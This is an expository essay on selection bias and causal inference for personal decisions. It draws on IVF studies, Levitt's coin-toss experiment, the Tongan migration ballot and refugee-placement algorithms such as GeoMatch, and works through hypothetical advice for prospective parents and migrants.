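Language models learn from text, and people's reasons for writing about their lives have little to do with representing everyone else. If each happy parent among the 640 in the example writes one post and each unhappy parent writes ten, looking for sympathy, the 16 percent who are unhappy write 65 percent of the posts. If half of the unhappy parents instead write nothing out of shame and everyone else writes one post, only 8 percent of the posts come from unhappy parents. A model that learned from the first collection would probably describe parenthood much more negatively than a model that learned from the second, although the parents are the same. Collecting more posts of the same kind would not help, because it would reproduce the same proportions more precisely.

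A capable model can explain selection bias to Ana if she asks, and its training data may include the studies of German and Swiss parents. That makes it a better source of advice than forum posts. But it cannot work out from the posts alone how much to correct for the bias, because they don't show how likely each kind of parent was to write.

### Weighting each rating by its chance of being observed

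Companies that recommend films have long had the same problem. People mostly watch films they expect to like, so the ratings of a horror film come mainly from people who enjoy horror. If a program uses those ratings to predict everyone else's, its predictions will be too high. Engineers can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting. They estimate the chance that each person would have rated the film and weight each rating by the inverse of that chance. A rating from someone who had a 25 percent chance of giving one counts four times, because it also stands for three similar people who gave none.

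In the example, people who would gain from parenthood have a 90 percent chance of having a child, and people who would lose have a 25 percent chance. Each parent's weight is 1 divided by that chance, so the weights are 1/0.9 = 1.11 and 1/0.25 = 4. The 540 happy parents then count as 600 people and the 100 unhappy parents as 400, and the weighted average is (600 − 400)/1,000 = +0.2, which is the true average. Weighting can also correct for dropout. If half of the unhappy parents stop answering, their chance of being in the data falls to 12.5 percent and their weight should be 8. An analyst who didn't know about the dropout would keep the weight at 4 and get +0.5.

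The method needs an accurate chance of becoming a parent for each person, which a program has to estimate from data collected before people decide. This is the same calculation as Balbo and Arpino's propensity score. If the data include only age and income, and these don't differ between people who would gain and people who would lose, the program will give everyone a 64 percent chance. The weights will then be equal, and the average will stay at +0.69. Questions such as how much people enjoy children, or what they expect to give up by having one, therefore help more than thousands of extra ratings, provided that people answered them before becoming parents.

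Weighting cannot correct for people who would never have the experience, because they give no ratings to weight. Suppose that 100 of the 400 people who would lose from parenthood would not have a child under any circumstances, and that these 100 would lose 3 points each instead of 1. The ratings are the same as before, with 540 happy parents and 100 unhappy ones. The unhappy parents now come from a group of 300, so each has a weight of 3, and the weighted average is (600 − 300)/900 = +0.33. The true average for all 1,000 people is (600 − 300 − 300)/1,000 = 0. Balbo and Arpino estimated the effect of a child only for people who had one, partly because an average for everyone would include people with little or no chance of parenthood.

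A very small chance of having a child also makes the estimate unreliable. If only one in 200 women of a certain kind has a child, her rating has to represent all 200, so one unusually easy baby could change the result for the whole group.

Collaborative filtering would predict a rating for the 100 people who never have children, but only by assuming that its formula holds for people unlike any parent in the data. No ratings exist to test that assumption. Studies that rely on chance don't fill this gap either. For example, chance helps determine which women who seek IVF have a child, but all of these women wanted one.

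Ana is better placed than those 100 people because she is undecided, and some women who were equally undecided have had children. If half of them did, each of their ratings would have a weight of only 2. But to find these women, a researcher would need a survey that asked women, before they became mothers, how sure they were about having children.

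## What lotteries and chance events show about parenthood and changes of career

Weighting and matching work only if researchers have recorded the traits that lead people to have children. Natural experiments don't need those records because chance determines who undergoes the event, as a visa lottery did for Tongans who applied to move to New Zealand. For parenthood, the outcome of fertility treatment is close to a lottery. For career changes, one economist persuaded thousands of people to let a coin toss influence decisions such as whether to leave a job.

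In the earlier example of 1,000 childless people, 600 would gain a point of life satisfaction from parenthood and 400 would lose one. If a coin toss decided who became parents, about 60 percent of each group would be people who stood to gain. The new parents would then average 0.2 points more than the childless group, which is the true average effect. The coin toss removes selection bias because it has nothing to do with how parenthood would suit someone.

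### The people whose choice depends on the coin

In practice, people can ignore a coin. Suppose the 1,000 fall into three groups:

| What they would do | Number | Average effect of a child |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child whatever the coin shows | 500 | +0.76 |
| Have a child only if it shows heads | 200 | +0.10 |
| Stay childless whatever the coin shows | 300 | −0.67 |

Half of each group gets heads. Among those 500 people, 350 have a child (70 percent), compared with 250 of the 500 who get tails (50 percent). The average change in satisfaction is (250 × 0.76 + 100 × 0.10)/500 = 0.40 after heads and (250 × 0.76)/500 = 0.38 after tails. Only people who followed the coin can have produced the difference of 0.02, and they make up 20 percent of the total, so the effect on them is

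0.02 / 0.20 = +0.10.

This is a local average effect, the average effect on the people whose situation the chance event changed. It is correct for the 200 people in the middle row but wrong for the other 800. Even if parenthood would make the 300 reluctant people twice as unhappy, the result would still be +0.10, because none of them has a child.

The calculation assumes that the coin affects satisfaction only by changing what people do, and that it doesn't lead anyone to do the opposite of what it shows. The calculation also magnifies errors. If something else makes the heads group 0.02 points happier, the estimate will be 0.1 too high when the coin sways 20 percent of people, and 0.5 too high when it sways only 4 percent.

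### Germans who had fertility treatment

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb, where it often fails to develop. *The Wished-For Children* (Huebener and Odermatt, 2025) compares IVF patients who had a biological child with patients who had none, using 1,174 responses from 722 people in German survey data from 2021 and 2022. All of them had wanted a child enough to seek treatment, so the comparison largely removes the difference between people who want children and people who don't.

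On a scale from 0 to 10, fathers were 0.56 points more satisfied with their lives than childless men (margin of error about 0.2 to 0.9). Mothers were 0.14 points more satisfied than childless women, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The mothers' gain came only in the child's first year, when most were on paid leave. After that the difference was close to zero, and the data rule out a lasting gain of more than 0.35 points or a loss of more than 0.28. The fathers' gain lasted until the oldest child was about nine.

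Mothers worked 12 fewer hours a week than childless women, did more of the housework and rated their relationships 0.61 points lower. They were more likely to say that they did much more than their fair share. Huebener and Odermatt suggest that this may explain why the mothers' gain was so brief. If they are right, how having a child would affect Ana depends partly on how she and her partner would divide the work.

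### Whether success is really a matter of chance

A single embryo transfer may be close to a lottery, but the chance of success falls with age. In Germany, about 32 percent of transfers lead to a birth for women aged 30 to 34, and 8 percent for women aged 41 to 44. Researchers can adjust for age more easily than for persistence, because patients decide whether to try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, a woman prepared to make four attempts has a 76 percent chance of becoming a mother (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 percent for a woman who would give up after one failure. Persistent women will therefore be overrepresented among the mothers, and they may also be richer, more resilient or keener on children.

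Danish women who continue fertility treatment after a failure differ on average from those who stop. Lundborg, Plug and Rasmussen (2017), in *Can Women Have Children and a Career?*, report that 6 percent of women stop after a first failed treatment, 12 percent after a second and 24 percent after a third. According to *The Unequal Battle Against Infertility*, college-educated Danish women are 25 percent more likely to have a live birth than women who dropped out of school. The paper rules out health, clinics and money as causes and attributes most of the gap to differences in ability, which partly affect who continues after a failure. Focus on Reproduction's *Socioeconomic status significantly affects fertility treatment outcomes, new study shows* also reports that better-off women are more likely to continue, even though Denmark offers three free treatments.

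Lundborg and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing women whose first embryo transfer succeeded with women whose first transfer failed. At that point nobody has had the chance to give up or persist. Bensnes, Huitfeldt and Leuven (2026), in *Reconciling Estimates of the Long-Term Earnings Effect of Fertility*, use the same approach in Norway, but point out that many women whose first attempt fails have a child later. The first attempt works like the coin in the example, and the local average effect is for women who would have a child only if it succeeded. Both studies measured earnings and employment, not life satisfaction.

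Huebener and Odermatt could not use this approach because their survey did not record how many treatments people had undergone, or whether a treatment had produced the child. They checked whether the two groups were alike in other ways. The women were similar in most respects, and the men were similar after adjustment for age, education and a few other traits. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers dropped these adjustments or also adjusted for other traits, such as the education of the patients' parents. But none of the recorded traits measures how satisfied people had been before treatment. Some patients stop because of stress and arguments with their partner, so the childless group may contain more people who were already unhappy, which would make the effect of having a child look better than it is.

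### Disappointed parents-to-be as a comparison group

Even if success were pure chance, the childless people in the German study would have tried and failed to have a child. Ana wants to compare motherhood with a childless life that she has chosen. Suppose that failed treatment leaves people 0.3 points less satisfied than choosing not to have children would. Compared with a chosen childless life, fathers would then be 0.26 points more satisfied and mothers 0.16 points less satisfied.

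Researchers disagree about how large the disappointment is and how long it lasts. Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad (2025), in *Career, Family, and IVF*, used medical and prescription records to follow Australian women. Women who were still childless five years after starting IVF had worse mental health throughout that time than women who had conceived. The difference could reflect the harm of failing, a benefit of having a child, or both. Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Infertility*, found that persistent infertility in Sweden leads to a long-run decline in mental health and makes couples less stable.

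Bensnes and colleagues also found effects on mental health in Norway, but these were short-lived and affected a minority of patients. They conclude that disappointment does not distort their estimates, which hardly change when they exclude the women who may have been affected. This is more reassuring about earnings than about life satisfaction, because sadness lowers life satisfaction directly, while a sad person may go on earning the same salary.

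The harm may depend on whether people give up the wish for a child. Focus on Reproduction's *Do children make you happier?* describes a study of women 11 to 17 years after fertility treatment, in which those who still wanted a child had worse mental health. Giving up the wish was easier for women with other fulfilling goals, such as a career. An undecided person who chooses to be childless presumably has a weaker wish to give up.

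Huebener and Odermatt acknowledge that they can't isolate disappointment, and think it debatable whether it is a bias or part of the effect. It is part of the effect for a couple deciding whether to start IVF, because they may be disappointed if treatment fails, but it is a bias for Ana.

### Mothers whose first two children are of the same sex

Another natural experiment gives a much more favourable result. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so those whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Priebe (2020), in *Quasi-experimental evidence for the causal link between fertility and subjective well-being*, used this to study 102,798 mothers of two or more children in 35 developing countries. Among mothers whose first two children were the same sex, 69.3 percent had a third, compared with 65.7 percent of the others.

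Mothers with a third child rated their lives 3.31 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.71 for mothers who had stopped at two. But the mothers with a third child were also nearly eight years older on average, less educated and more likely to live in the countryside. When Priebe used the sex of the first two children as a source of chance variation in who had a third, a third child instead raised life satisfaction by 0.45 to 0.58 points. The increase was accompanied by greater satisfaction with family life, friendships and how other people treated the mothers.

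The calculation is the same as in the invented example. Mothers whose first two children were of the same sex averaged 3.45 and the others 3.43, and dividing the difference of 0.02 by 0.036 gives about 0.55. The estimate depends on a very small difference, which could have other causes. If having two children of the same sex made mothers even 0.01 points more satisfied in some other way, perhaps because the children shared clothes or a bedroom, the estimate would be too high by about 0.28.

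Even if it is accurate, Priebe's estimate applies to fewer than 4 in 100 of these mothers, the ones who had a third child because their first two were of the same sex. Whatever the sexes of the first two, about 66 in 100 would have had a third and 31 in 100 would have stopped at two. The estimate doesn't contradict the German result, which concerns having any children at all in a rich country. A mother of two sons in one of the 35 countries could learn something from the estimate, but Ana could learn almost nothing from it about having a first child.

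### A coin toss for people who can't decide

For *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt opened a website in 2013 for anyone struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or have a child. Visitors rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a simulated coin. Heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Levitt recorded 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people two and six months later.

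For decisions that independent raters judged important, getting heads in the coin toss made people 11 percentage points more likely to report making the change. Among people whose decision depended on the coin, making the change raised happiness after six months by an estimated 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error from about 0.9 to 3.4. This implies that people who got heads were only about 0.24 points happier on average than people who got tails (0.112 × 2.15). After two months there was no clear effect on happiness.

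If undecided people weighed their options well, they should on average be about equally happy whichever they chose. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. This conclusion applies to people willing to let a coin sway them, not to everyone thinking of leaving a job. A contented employee would probably not have visited the study's website.

The results for individual decisions are much less precise:

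| Decision | Tosses | Extra chance of the change after heads | Effect on happiness after six months | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit a job | 2,186 | 7 points | +5.2 | +0.7 to +9.7 |
| Go back to school | 1,203 | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |
| Have a child | 415 | 19 points | −0.5 | −3.0 to +2.1 |

An average rise of 5.2 points would take someone from 3 out of 10 to more than 8, which is hard to believe. The coin toss changed the decisions of so few people who were thinking of quitting that a small error in the comparison would produce a large error in the estimate. The result is some evidence that quitting helped those people, but very weak evidence about how much. For going back to school, the data are consistent with a large gain or a large loss.

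Almost nobody who conceived after the toss could have had a baby within six months. The estimate for having a child can therefore reflect deciding to have one, trying to conceive or being pregnant, but hardly life as a parent.

Many people also dropped out of the study. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six, partly because the study ended before 3,655 people were due to get the second one. To check for bias, he had asked participants to name a friend or relative he could survey as well, and about 30 percent did. Among people facing important decisions, 75 percent of those whose friend said they had followed the coin completed the six-month survey, compared with 68 percent of those whose friend said they had not. Levitt calculates that this kind of bias could account for 25 to 30 percent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six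 months.

A more serious bias would arise if happy people answered more often after heads and unhappy people more often after tails, but Levitt found no sign of this. The friends also rated participants who had made a change as happier, by 1.4 points, compared with 1.3 in the participants' own ratings. This makes it less likely that people exaggerated their happiness to justify a change. But too few friends answered to check the 2.15-point estimate, which still depends on participants' own reports. The participants were also unusual, since most had heard of the site through Levitt's *Freakonomics* podcast, blog and related media, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated.

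### Trials that let some people choose

A standard randomised trial gives the average effect on everyone who takes part, which may hide a gain for people who would choose the option and a loss for people who wouldn't. A trial can separate the two by letting some participants choose. Suppose researchers recruit people who are considering retraining as teachers. They assign half of them by lottery to retrain or to stay in their jobs, and let the other half decide. A few years later, everyone rates their life:

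| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assigned to retrain | 7.2 |
| Assigned to stay | 7.0 |
| Chose to retrain (60 percent of those who could choose) | 8.0 |
| Chose to stay (40 percent) | 7.0 |

Because chance also decided who was allowed to choose, about 60 percent of the people assigned to retrain would have chosen it anyway, and they should average 8.0 too. The rest must then average 6.0, since 7.2 = 0.6 × 8.0 + 0.4 × 6.0. The people assigned to stay average 7.0 overall, and those among them who would have chosen to stay should also average 7.0, so those who would have chosen to retrain must average 7.0 as well. Retraining therefore adds 1 point on average for people who would choose it and subtracts 1 point for people who wouldn't. The lottery alone would have shown only the overall average gain of 0.2.

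The method assumes that being allowed to choose doesn't itself make people more satisfied. It also requires people to accept the lottery's result, which few would do when choosing a career and nobody should have to do when deciding whether to have a child.

With three or more options, each equation has more than one unknown, and the data give only a range for each group. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, work out the narrowest range the data allow. In their design, all participants first state which option they prefer, and are then randomly assigned either to enter the randomised trial or to choose for themselves. They tested this design on the effects of partisan news. In a trial of retraining, researchers could also ask how strong each preference was and report results separately for people who were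 almost evenly torn.

### The eager, the undecided and the unwilling

The IVF studies apply best to people who are eager for a child, especially couples considering treatment. Patients tend to be older, richer and better educated than other parents, and the effect of a child may vary with age and income. Huebener and Odermatt suspect that people who undergo IVF gain more from a child than others do, which would make the estimates upper limits for parents in general.

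Levitt's experiment provides evidence about undecided people, but only for changes whose effects appear within months. Ana is undecided about having a child, so she has to rely on evidence from people who were eager to have one. If they gain more than she would, and if disappointment lowers the ratings of patients who remained childless, then the German estimate for mothers is too high for her. That estimate was already close to zero after the first year, so on this evidence she should not expect motherhood to raise her life satisfaction much in the long run, and it might lower it a little. The estimate covers only satisfaction, so she might still prefer life as a mother.

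No chance event shows how parenthood would affect people who firmly don't want children, so the nearest evidence comes from parents who had more children than they wanted. Buchinger, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *How a Mismatch Between Actual and Desired Fertility Relates to Well-Being*, analysed survey answers from 23,843 people in Germany. Dolan (2026) reports in *Not having children isn't linked to lower happiness* that those with more children than they had wanted were less satisfied with their lives. Dolan also reports that childless people, whether or not by choice, were about as happy as people who had the number they wanted. But the survey questioned people only once, so some unhappy parents may have decided afterwards that they had wanted fewer children.

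## Using research on migrants to advise a prospective migrant

Sela, a hypothetical 33-year-old teacher in Tonga, is thinking of moving to New Zealand with her husband and children. Tonga is a group of Pacific islands with about 100,000 people, and its income per person is about a seventh of New Zealand's. Unlike Ana, Sela has evidence from a lottery that decided which of several thousand Tongans like her could go.

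Since 2002, New Zealand has let up to 250 Tongans a year settle permanently through a ballot. Any citizen aged 18 to 45 who meets English, health and character requirements can enter the ballot. A winner who then finds a full-time job in New Zealand can bring a spouse and unmarried children.

### Winners and losers of the ballot

*Miserable Migrants?* (Stillman, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) compared people who moved after winning one of the 2002–05 ballots with people who had entered and lost. The chance of winning was about 10 percent. In 2005 the researchers interviewed 101 migrant households, who had been in New Zealand for 11 months on average, and 124 households in Tonga whose applicant had lost. In 2008 they reinterviewed 89 of the migrant households and 75 of the losing households.

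About 15 percent of the winners had not moved, some because they couldn't find a job in time, and the researchers adjusted for this in the same way as for people who ignore a coin toss. None of the losers had reached New Zealand by another route. The local average effect is therefore the average effect on everyone who moved through the ballot, not just on a small group swayed by chance.

Within a year, applicants who moved earned NZ$321 a week more than the NZ$117 that those who lost the ballot earned in Tonga. By the second survey, migration had raised household income to about four times what it would have been. Food, including what families grew or caught themselves, made up 81 percent of spending in Tonga and about a third among migrants.

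Migrating had mixed effects on how people felt. The researchers asked five questions about how much of the past month people had felt happy, calm, cheerful, low or nervous. They also asked people to place themselves on two ten-step ladders, one running from the poorest people to the rich and one from people nobody respects to the very respected. Migrants were asked which step they had been on when they last lived in Tonga.

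| Measure, about four years after the move | Ballot losers' average | Effect of migrating | Change that migrants recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (1–5) | 4.3 | −0.8 | Not asked |
| Four other mental-health questions (4–20) | 12.5 | +2.9 | Not asked |
| Welfare ladder (1–10) | 6.1 | No clear effect | Men +0.8, women +0.7 |
| Respect ladder (1–10) | 6.8 | −0.9 | Men +0.7, women no clear change |
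| Whether income meets needs (1–4) | 2.2 | +0.2 | Not asked |

The fall in happiness is too large to be due to chance, with a margin of error from about −0.6 to −1.1. It did not appear in the first survey. The gain on the other four questions grew between the surveys because the migrants' scores fell by only a point or so, while the losers' scores fell by 2.5. Tonga was in a recession by then. Many of the losers did not take part in the second survey, so the gain of 2.9 may partly reflect who remained in the comparison group.

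Many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants in Tonga, where they earned more than about 73 percent of people. In New Zealand they started as farmhands, cleaners and labourers, earning about three quarters of the median wage. A fall in respect is easy to understand after such a change, even for someone whose pay has almost quadrupled.

After moving, the migrants rated themselves the same on the welfare ladder and lower on the respect ladder. A program that learned only from people in Tonga would have predicted a climb of about two steps on each. Among people in Tonga, an extra NZ$100 a week went with a place about half a step higher on each ladder, and migration raised weekly pay by about NZ$400.

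### What the migrants remembered

Migrants recalled moving up a ladder, but a comparison with people who lost the migration lottery shows no change in their position. Men recalled gaining respect, but the comparison shows that migrants lost it. Because a lottery chose the migrants, they should have started at about the same position as the losers, who put themselves at 6.8 on the respect ladder. But the migrants put themselves at about 5.9 and recalled gaining half a step on average, which implies that they remembered their position in Tonga as about 5.4.

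Stillman and colleagues suggest that the migrants re-rated their old lives from a new reference point. Someone who has lived in Auckland has seen how much money and standing people can have, so she may leave her present life on the same step and move her old one down. This would be a response shift. The recession can't explain the discrepancy, because it would have lowered the losers' ratings, which were higher than the ratings the migrants gave their old lives.

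Tongans who work in New Zealand for a season and then go home do report a higher place on the welfare ladder than people in households without a seasonal worker. Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues think, in *The Long-Term Impacts of International Migration*, that seasonal workers keep judging themselves by Tongan standards because they aren't trying to settle. That fits the hypothesis, but seasonal workers also start out poorer than ballot applicants, so extra money may move them further up the ladder.

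Stillman and colleagues conclude that recollections are an unreliable guide to how well-being has changed. That is right if the aim is to learn how people rate each life while they are living it. But if the migrants' standards have changed, a 6 in Auckland and a 6 in Tonga don't represent the same level of well-being, and the comparison with the losers is distorted too. A migrant who rates both lives today at least uses one standard for both, provided she remembers the old life correctly. Researchers could separate changes in standards from errors in memory by asking migrants and losers to place the same fictional person on the ladder. Gibson and colleagues recommend this method, known as anchoring with vignettes, for future work.

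If Sela asks a cousin in Auckland whether moving was worth it, the cousin will compare her present life with a past that she now judges by New Zealand standards. Her "yes" may be sincere and well founded by those standards, but Sela can't infer from it that the cousin feels happier or more respected than she would have felt at home. Judging by their plans, most migrants in the survey would have said yes. On average, they put the chance of going back to live in Tonga within five years at 0.06 percent, and the chance of spending most of their retirement there at 3.5 percent.

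### Ten years later

Between late 2013 and early 2015, Gibson and colleagues surveyed 194 of the 307 ballot winners who had ever moved, along with 182 losers. Migrants earned NZ$340 a week more than they would have in Tonga, a gain of 271 percent, which was already close to this size in the first year. They were also 30 percentage points more likely to have a paid job, and their households had about NZ$7,900 more in savings.

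Their mental health was still better, by 0.87 points on the total for all five questions (with a margin of error from about 0.1 to 1.6), which is less than half the gain after one year. On the welfare ladder they were still level with people in Tonga. Gibson and colleagues published no separate figure for happiness, so it isn't clear whether the fall in happiness at four years lasted.

The migrants' occupational status did not recover either. Gibson and colleagues contacted 12 migrants who had been teachers in Tonga, all of whom had applied for teaching jobs in New Zealand. Six had become teachers again, and all six had trained further after arriving. The others included a social worker, a bus driver and two farm supervisors. This is the most useful detail in the study for Sela, although the sample is small.

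In *The Long-Term Impact of International Migration on Economic Decision-Making*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) used the same survey to test whether migration changes preferences. They point out that if it did, moving could look worthwhile beforehand and not afterwards, even if the pay was exactly as expected. They measured willingness to take risks, patience and belief in markets, partly with games played for real money, and found no significant effect on any of them. On an 11-point scale of willingness to take risks, the data rule out a change of more than about 0.3 points either way.

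The migrants were not already like New Zealanders when they arrived. Seventy percent of them said most people can be trusted, compared with 57 percent of people born in New Zealand. Gibson and colleagues infer that other big changes people choose, such as marriage or having a child, may also leave preferences unchanged. That goes well beyond their evidence. Patience and attitudes to risk affect how a person pursues what she cares about, whereas Paul's examples of a transformed parent concern changes in what she cares about. The researchers did not ask anyone whether church, family or career mattered more to them than before.

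### What applicants expect to earn

McKenzie, Gibson and Stillman (2007), in *A Land of Milk and Honey with Streets Paved with Gold*, found that would-be emigrants in Tonga expected too little from work in New Zealand, contrary to the common claim that people leave home with inflated hopes. They asked applicants how likely they thought they were to find work there and what they might earn, then compared the answers with what the ballot migrants earned. The applicants' expectations were too low for both good and bad outcomes. McKenzie and colleagues think the applicants gave too much weight to the few migrants who had struggled to find a job. Relatives abroad may also have understated their incomes to discourage requests for money.

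Sela's cousin therefore has a reason to understate her pay, even if she is positive about the move as a whole. Sela should ask a relative what the local wage is for a particular job, because the answer doesn't reveal the relative's own finances.

Applicants may still overestimate how much money they will have left after paying for housing and food. Samoa News' *The Pacific visa lotteries* describes Maxine, a Tongan ballot winner who works at the Ministry of Finance and hopes to send one of her parents about NZ$200 a week. In the ten-year survey, migrant households sent about NZ$1,650 a year to Tonga, or NZ$32 a week.

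### Other migrants, and those who leave

Few prospective migrants can learn from the results of a migration lottery. Most studies of migrants' well-being compare them with people born in the new country, or with people who stayed behind. Comparing migrants with natives doesn't show how satisfied the migrants would have been at home. Stillman and colleagues describe a study of 13 European countries that made this comparison and found immigrants less satisfied, from which the researcher concluded that migrating lowers satisfaction. In China, people who had moved from the countryside to cities were less happy than rural residents with less than half their income. Rural residents are a more relevant comparison group, but unhappy villagers may be the most likely to leave. Matching on recorded traits helps only as far as those traits explain who leaves, and the same limit applies to studies of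 parents.

Migrants who go home are the hardest to find. Only one of the 101 households in the first Tongan survey had returned after four years, and Gibson and colleagues observed no return over the decade. But they reached only 64 percent of those who had moved, and passport records show that 42 of the 307 were outside New Zealand on one day in late 2012. Some were presumably travelling, and others had moved on to Australia. Scimex's *Pacific migrants employed but paid less* reports that fewer than 80 percent of migrants from Tonga and Samoa, on all kinds of visa, were still in New Zealand twelve years after gaining residence, and that satisfaction with New Zealand was generally high but declined over the first three years.

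Migrants who stay abroad are not necessarily content. Mary Nau, an immigration adviser in the Tongan capital, told Samoa News that some migrants are still struggling after decades but will not return because their families would see them as failures. If she is right, judging migration by how many people return will make it look better than it was for these migrants.

### Systems that recommend where to settle

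Governments already use predictions based on earlier migrants' lives, mostly to decide where refugees should live. The best-known system is GeoMatch, developed by the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. According to the lab's *Factsheet GeoMatch 2023* (2023), the program learns from past migrants' characteristics, such as gender, country of origin and education, and from how they fared where they settled. For each new arrival, it then predicts an outcome in every available place, which is imputation because she will live in only one of them.

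A second step assigns people to places. Suppose two refugees, Amal and Yusuf, arrive when two towns have room for one person each, and the program predicts these chances of finding work:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Amal | 50% | 40% |
| Yusuf | 45% | 15% |

Sending Amal to Town A and Yusuf to Town B would produce 0.65 jobs on average (0.50 + 0.15). The opposite assignment would produce 0.85 (0.40 + 0.45), so a program that maximises employment sends Amal to Town B, although her own chances are better in Town A. The Dutch version also takes into account refugees who have not yet arrived, because a place that one person takes is no longer available to someone who might do better there.

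Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, tested the method on past records from the United States and Switzerland. Stanford University puts the projected rise in employment at roughly 40 percent in the United States and 75 percent in Switzerland. Both figures are relative increases. The Dutch asylum agency's target of a one-third improvement, for example, is a gain of four percentage points, from 12 refugees in 100 finding work within a year to about 16.

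Switzerland has been testing the system since 2018. Stanford Impact Labs' *An AI Solution for Refugee Resettlement* describes a design that places half the refugees with the program's guidance and half at random, then compares their employment over several years to test whether the projections hold. In early 2024 the responsible Swiss minister, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), was still referring to a predicted increase. The Dutch agency began its project in 2021 and has been running a trial since 2025. It plans a large-scale rollout, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*.

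For *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) obtained 35 documents about the Dutch version of GeoMatch, mostly through freedom of information requests. They found that it counts a refugee as a success if she worked even one day in the 12 months after moving into her home. The training data also leave out people who later moved to another region, because it is hard to tell which region to credit for their outcome. About 20 percent of refugees in the Netherlands relocate, and moving away is one of the few signs in the records that someone disliked where officials had put her.

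Alajak and colleagues also found that age, the date of placement and country of origin influenced the predictions much more than work experience did. They conclude that the program does not meaningfully match people by skill and risks discriminating. The risk is real, but their ranking of factors is weaker evidence for the claim about skill, because it adds up each factor's influence over all refugees. Experience in computing will rank low if few refugees have it, even if it strongly affects the predictions for those who do.

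The developers say that officials can overrule any recommendation, and Stanford Impact Labs' *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions* adds that the developers check whether any group ends up worse off. The Utrecht researchers reply that staff cannot see how the program reaches its recommendations, which would make it hard to know when to overrule one. Human placement also has faults. Forced Migration Review points out that agencies rarely record why they sent a refugee to a particular place.

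Better data on jobs would not show whether newcomers get the other things they value. The Tongan migration was a great success by the Dutch measure, since most of the migrants found work, but after four years they were less often happy and felt less respected. A recommender could also learn to predict those outcomes if agencies asked refugees about them a few years after placement. It would then need a rule for weighing a job against being happy or respected, and newcomers would disagree about what that rule should be.

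### Advice for two applicants

An adviser could tell Sela that she has about a one in ten chance of winning, though Gibson and colleagues put it nearer one in thirteen. If she wins and moves, she will probably earn three to four times as much, with most of the increase starting in the first year. She has perhaps an even chance of teaching again, and should plan to retrain. Four years after moving, people like her were calmer and less often low than those who stayed, but they were also less often happy and felt less respected. It is unknown whether the loss of respect fades. Almost none of them planned to return. Her most likely gain is money and her most likely loss is the respect of colleagues and neighbours, so she could decide for herself how much that respect matters to her.

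Tiago, a hypothetical accountant in Portugal with a job offer in Canada, should not expect the Tongan results to apply to him. He would be moving between two rich countries and keeping his profession, and his pay is unlikely to quadruple. There is also no lottery that decided which people like him moved and which stayed. The adviser can suggest that he ask Portuguese accountants in Canada, and accountants in Portugal who turned down a similar offer, how often they felt happy or calm in the past month. Comparing their answers doesn't require anyone to remember life before the move, though the two groups may differ in ways that led one of them to go.

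He should also talk to people who came back, though they may now judge Canada by Portuguese standards, just as the Tongans may have judged Tonga by New Zealand's. If a program recommends a smaller city over Toronto because accountants find work there faster, he can treat that as a forecast about work and ask separately about friends, language and winters. Unlike Ana, he can try the life and leave it. Telling his family before he goes that he will decide after two years whether to stay would make it easier to come home if he is unhappy.

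## How much people differ in their response to the same event

The Tongan ballot shows how migration affected applicants on average, but Sela wants to know how it would affect her. If everyone responded to an event in much the same way, the likeness premise would hold and she could rely on the average. But if responses differ widely, which statisticians call heterogeneous effects, the average may be a poor guide for most people.

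### The average, the group and one person

Suppose four women are each deciding whether to have a child. Eva and Fay have partners who would do half the childcare, and Gina and Hana do not. Each woman would give one rating to a life with a child and another to a life without one, but she will live only one of those lives.

| | Rating with a child, Y(1) | Rating without, Y(0) | Effect | Life she leads | Rating the survey records |
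|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 9 | 6 | +3 | Mother | 9 |
| Fay | 8 | 7 | +1 | Childless | 7 |
| Gina | 5 | 8 | −3 | Childless | 8 |
| Hana | 6 | 7 | −1 | Mother | 6 |

The average effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone, which here is (3 + 1 − 3 − 1)/4 = 0. A researcher could truthfully report that having a child makes no difference to these women's life satisfaction on average, although it would change each woman's rating by at least a point.

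The conditional average effect is the average effect among people with given characteristics. It is +2 for women whose partners would share the childcare and −2 for the others. In the survey, comparing Eva's 9 with Fay's 7 gives the first figure, and comparing Hana's 6 with Gina's 8 gives the second. A real survey would need many women in each group and no selection within the groups.

No survey can measure an experience's effect on one person. Suppose Eva and Fay would both rate motherhood 9 and a childless life 7. Their individual effects would then both be +2, instead of +3 and +1, but the survey would record the same ratings.

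Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* that even a randomised trial cannot generally reveal how likely a person is to do better with a treatment than without it. Suppose 60 percent of people end up satisfied both in the group that undergoes an event and in the group that does not. The event may affect nobody. Or it may make 40 percent satisfied who would otherwise have been dissatisfied, do the reverse to another 40 percent, and leave 20 percent satisfied either way. Both possibilities would produce the same data, so Ana could not learn from a trial how many mothers are what Paul calls Unlucky Parents.

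The average effect of an event can also be positive even when most people lose. Parnas and colleagues give the example of a policy that slightly lowers many small salaries and greatly raises a few large ones. Similarly, if an event lowers life satisfaction by 0.2 points for nine people in ten and raises it by 3 points for the tenth, the average effect is +0.12 points. An adviser who recommended the event because of this average would make nine clients in ten slightly worse off.

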